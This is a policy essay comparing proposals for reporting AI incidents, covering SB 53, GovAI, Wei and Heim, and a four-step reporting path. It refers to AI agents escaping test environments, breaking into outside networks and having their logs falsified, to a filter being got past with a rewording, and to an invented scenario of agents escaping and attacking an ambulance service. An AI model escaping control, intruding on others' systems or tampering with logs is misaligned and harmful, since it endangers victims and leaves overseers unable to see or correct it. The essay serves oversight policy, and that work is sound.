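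Ortega proposes an unusual definition of an incident: any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case". The developer would write this case before releasing a frontier system, as a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur attack a water company, because a filter blocks such requests. A user then finds a wording that gets past the filter and posts it online as a joke. Ortega's regime would require the developer to report this within 24 hours, whereas California's law wouldn't require a report because no one was injured.

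This definition includes near misses automatically and adapts to each model. But the developer writes the argument, and if it makes few or vague claims, there is little for an event to weaken. Officials would have to check every argument before release, which is more work than reading incident reports. The regime also covers only publicly released systems, while the best-known incidents of 2026 happened in testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such arguments for internal use too.

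GovAI's recommendations fit those incidents better. One would require developers to preserve specified data, and another is that it should become easier to establish whose agent took an action. A company that finds an intruder on its servers may see only the address of a rented computer. Until someone traces the intruder to a developer, which took days in the Hugging Face case, the company doesn't know whom to ask, and the developer may not know that it has anything to report.

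Wei and Heim offer designers a checklist, not a complete regime. Its seven items are the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. The goal shapes the other choices. For example, China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government since 2023, but a safety engineer would learn very little from such reports about why agents escape.

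Wei and Heim also suggest opening several reporting channels when different groups hold different information. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation staff. When an AI agent escapes, the developer has its logs, but a cloud company may notice the unusual traffic first, and only the victim knows what was damaged. Someone then has to match the reports to keep one escape from being counted as three.

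*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, works within the existing law and treats it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The report urges California to think carefully now about which companies to cover and how to triage incident information, because early choices will shape the system for years.

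*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom has since signed laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors, which may fill part of the gap.

The proposals also differ on how quickly developers should report, partly because reports have several uses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists three in its case for a UK scheme: monitoring how AI causes harm in practice, coordinating the response to major incidents, and spotting early signs of larger harms. Only an emergency response needs information within hours. A developer could send a short notice at once and a full account a few weeks later, when it understands what happened.

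### The argument for starting voluntarily

The case for a voluntary scheme has four premises, though the last often goes unstated:

1. Nobody yet knows which AI events are worth reporting, so a legal definition written now will probably be wrong.
2. Agencies lack staff who can use the reports.
3. Candour is fragile, and compulsion would damage it.
4. A voluntary scheme would meanwhile produce enough reports to learn from.

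The first premise has some support. New York replaced its definition before it ever applied, and *Trust but Verify* warns that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies, although it gives equal weight to the danger of delay. But some cases are clear even if others are not. People can reasonably disagree about whether an agent that fills in a web form has escaped control. An agent that breaks into another company's servers, however, has done something that would be a crime for a person, and lawmakers have been defining that crime for decades. They could require reports of break-ins now and settle the harder cases later.

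The second premise is weak because a voluntary scheme needs the same staff. Two NASA analysts read each pilot's report even though reporting was voluntary. If officials can't understand a report of an agent's escape, it hardly matters whether the developer sent it willingly. The shortage of staff is a reason to hire people before opening any scheme, and perhaps to keep the first list of events that must be reported short.

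A more serious worry is that compulsory reporting could make developers less candid. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the state released its recommendations. The lawsuit may make other developers wary of disclosing incidents, but a voluntary report could be just as useful to a claimant as a compulsory one. Legal protection could encourage candour in both kinds of report, as it did in Danish aviation, though Denmark mainly protected individuals, and a company facing a state lawsuit may be harder to reassure.

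The fourth premise is the weakest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), part of an index of developers' safety practices, found it unclear how members of the Frontier Model Forum were using their information-sharing agreement. A regulator can't rely on a scheme whose results it can't see, though the agreement may work well in private. To avoid repeating Britain's experience with pay reporting, a voluntary AI scheme would have to disclose how many members had sent reports, and the government would have to commit in advance to act if too few did.

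### The argument for compelling reports now

Supporters of an immediate duty can argue as follows:

1. Only a few developers would have to report, so the cost would be small.
2. Serious incidents harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk.
3. Developers have so far disclosed incidents when and how they chose.
4. A legal duty would bring out incidents that they now hide or disclose late.

Voluntary cooperation is easier with so few developers, because their chief executives could all meet in one room. Peer pressure had some effect among American nuclear operators, but unlike AI developers, they didn't compete for customers, and at Peach Bottom they still needed a regulator's support.

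An opponent could answer the second premise by arguing that liability for the damage its agents do would give OpenAI a reason to prevent attacks, even if it didn't have to report them. That works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the developer can pay the damages. Attribution is unreliable, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt a developer before it had compensated everyone.

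The third premise needs some qualification, because duties in the EU and California were already in force in the summer of 2026. Developers kept their discretion because most of the known incidents fell outside those duties, or arguably did. They also disclosed more than the law required. However, GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents not only from developers but also from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators. The public would still not know about an incident that all of these sources missed or chose not to reveal.

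The evidence counts most against the fourth premise. American hospitals reported few of their harmful events even where state law required it, and an AI law with small fines and no routine checks may do no better. A reporting requirement therefore needs a way to find unreported events, such as audits of developers' logs.

Some people who are wary of regulation accept limited compulsion. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. For severe events, the case for requiring reports now is stronger than the case for waiting, because these events are the most clearly defined and outsiders have the most at stake in them. Near misses are harder to define and probably far more numerous, so it makes sense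 to try voluntary reporting for them first, provided that someone measures how well it works.

### An illustrative path in four steps

The path below is illustrative, and its thresholds are invented. A legislature passes all four steps in one Act. Each step begins when its trigger occurs, without another vote.

| Step | Trigger | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protected voluntary channel | The Act takes effect | Anyone may report to an office that cannot punish. Nobody can use the report against the sender, but the underlying facts remain usable. |
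| 2. Duty to report severe events | Six months later, even if the detailed rules are unfinished | The largest developers must report any death, serious injury or break-in at an outside organisation. They have 72 hours from when they knew or should have known. |
| 3. Duty to report near misses | A yearly audit of a large developer's logs finds that it reported fewer than half of the near misses in the sample | That developer must report every near miss within a week. |
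| 4. Independent investigation | A death, or failures with the same cause at two developers within a year | A board obtains the logs, publishes the cause and checks the repairs. |

The second step would start on a fixed date to avoid a delay like CIRCIA's. Until the agency finishes its rules, developers would use a short form set out in the Act.

In the third step, auditors look for near misses themselves, so they can distinguish a developer that had none from one that didn't report them. The trigger also applies to each developer separately, so a developer can escape the duty only through its own reporting. This avoids the free-rider problem that weakens a threat against a whole industry.

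Suppose the Act takes effect in January. In March, an agent that Harrow Labs is testing escapes its test environment through a flaw in software that several developers use. It tries to log in to a hospital supplier's network, but the password it found has expired, and a monitor shuts the agent down. In September, an agent at Corrie AI, another invented developer, escapes through the same flaw and breaks into an ambulance service's dispatch system. Dispatchers work on paper for three hours, but no patient is harmed. California's current law probably wouldn't require a report of either event.

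Harrow's near miss happens during the first step, so the company can choose whether to report it. If it reports, the office warns other developers about the flaw without naming Harrow. Corrie then has six months to fix its software, which may prevent the September break-in.

If Harrow stays silent, Corrie's agent escapes in September. The second step began in July, so Corrie must report within 72 hours. The ambulance service can send its own report and can still sue Corrie and demand the agent's logs. The office then warns other developers about the flaw, six months later than it could have. It does not open an investigation, because nobody has died and it knows of only one failure.

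The following January, auditors find 30 near misses in a sample of Harrow's logs. Harrow had reported only 12 of them, or 40%, so it must report every near miss from then on. The sample includes the March escape, so the office learns that the same flaw let agents out at two developers within a year. It calls in the investigation board ten months after the first escape.

A legislature that couldn't accept this delay could start the second and third steps together, which is closer to what GovAI recommends. Developers and officials would then have to agree immediately on what counts as a near miss. The 50% cutoff is arbitrary too. A developer with only four or five near misses in its sample could fall below it by chance, so auditors should combine several years of data when the numbers are small.

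California and the EU already require reports of some severe events, so they would skip the first step. They would need to widen their definitions and add a protected channel for reporting everything else.

### Practical objections

A collection of reports about how AI agents escape would be useful to anyone planning an attack, particularly if some of the flaws were still unfixed. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so rivals can't request them, but hackers could still steal them. The state could reduce this danger by collecting less. A first notice needs to include only what happened, when, and whether the danger continues. The developer could keep the technical details, under a duty to preserve them, until an investigator needed them.

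Reports can also reveal trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its agents. SB 53 requires the emergency office to leave these out of its yearly summary, along with anything that would compromise public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. These exclusions are broad, and cautious officials might publish little more than the total number of reports. Requiring developers to mark the secret parts of each report and justify keeping them secret would help officials use the rest. California's November recommendations would give state regulators the unredacted findings of independent verifiers, so regulators would at least see what is withheld from the public.

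American developers might argue that a reporting duty is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express views on controversial subjects.

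Incident reports are easier to defend legally because governments have long required factual accounts of crashes, spills and injuries, and a confidential report doesn't make a company say anything in public. SB 53's deception category is probably the most open to legal challenge, because a developer has to judge whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and explain why it qualifies. A form limited to dates, actions and damage would carry less legal risk.

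Overlapping state duties will be a modest nuisance at first, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's definition. If California widens its definition and the others don't, a developer might have to report a break-in to California within two days and to the EU within five under the code of practice, but not have to report it to New York. Dixon and Frase warn that separate state schemes tend to produce inconsistent data. The states could prevent much of this without Congress by accepting a common form and sending one another copies of reports. Developers would then work to the shortest deadline.

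The hardest practical problem may be finding people who can understand the reports. A handful of specialists could closely study the current number of reports. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, which is fewer than eight a month.

Near misses could greatly increase the number of reports. If there were 300 for every disclosed incident, the highest ratio in the medical estimate that Wei and Heim cite, the same developers would report about 2,250 a month. An analyst reading ten a day would finish about 200 a month, so the office would need 23 analysts if two people read each report, as at NASA. California could afford them, but people with the right skills can usually earn more at the companies submitting the reports. The state's emergency office can recruit at least some specialists, since one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has joined it.

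Outside auditors could share the work, but they depend on developers for future business. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. California's recommendations suggest that state officials might assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own.

Dixon and Frase also propose collecting some data automatically, which would save both sides time and give developers less control over what officials see. But logs were falsified in the Hugging Face case, so such a system would have to draw on records that agents cannot alter.
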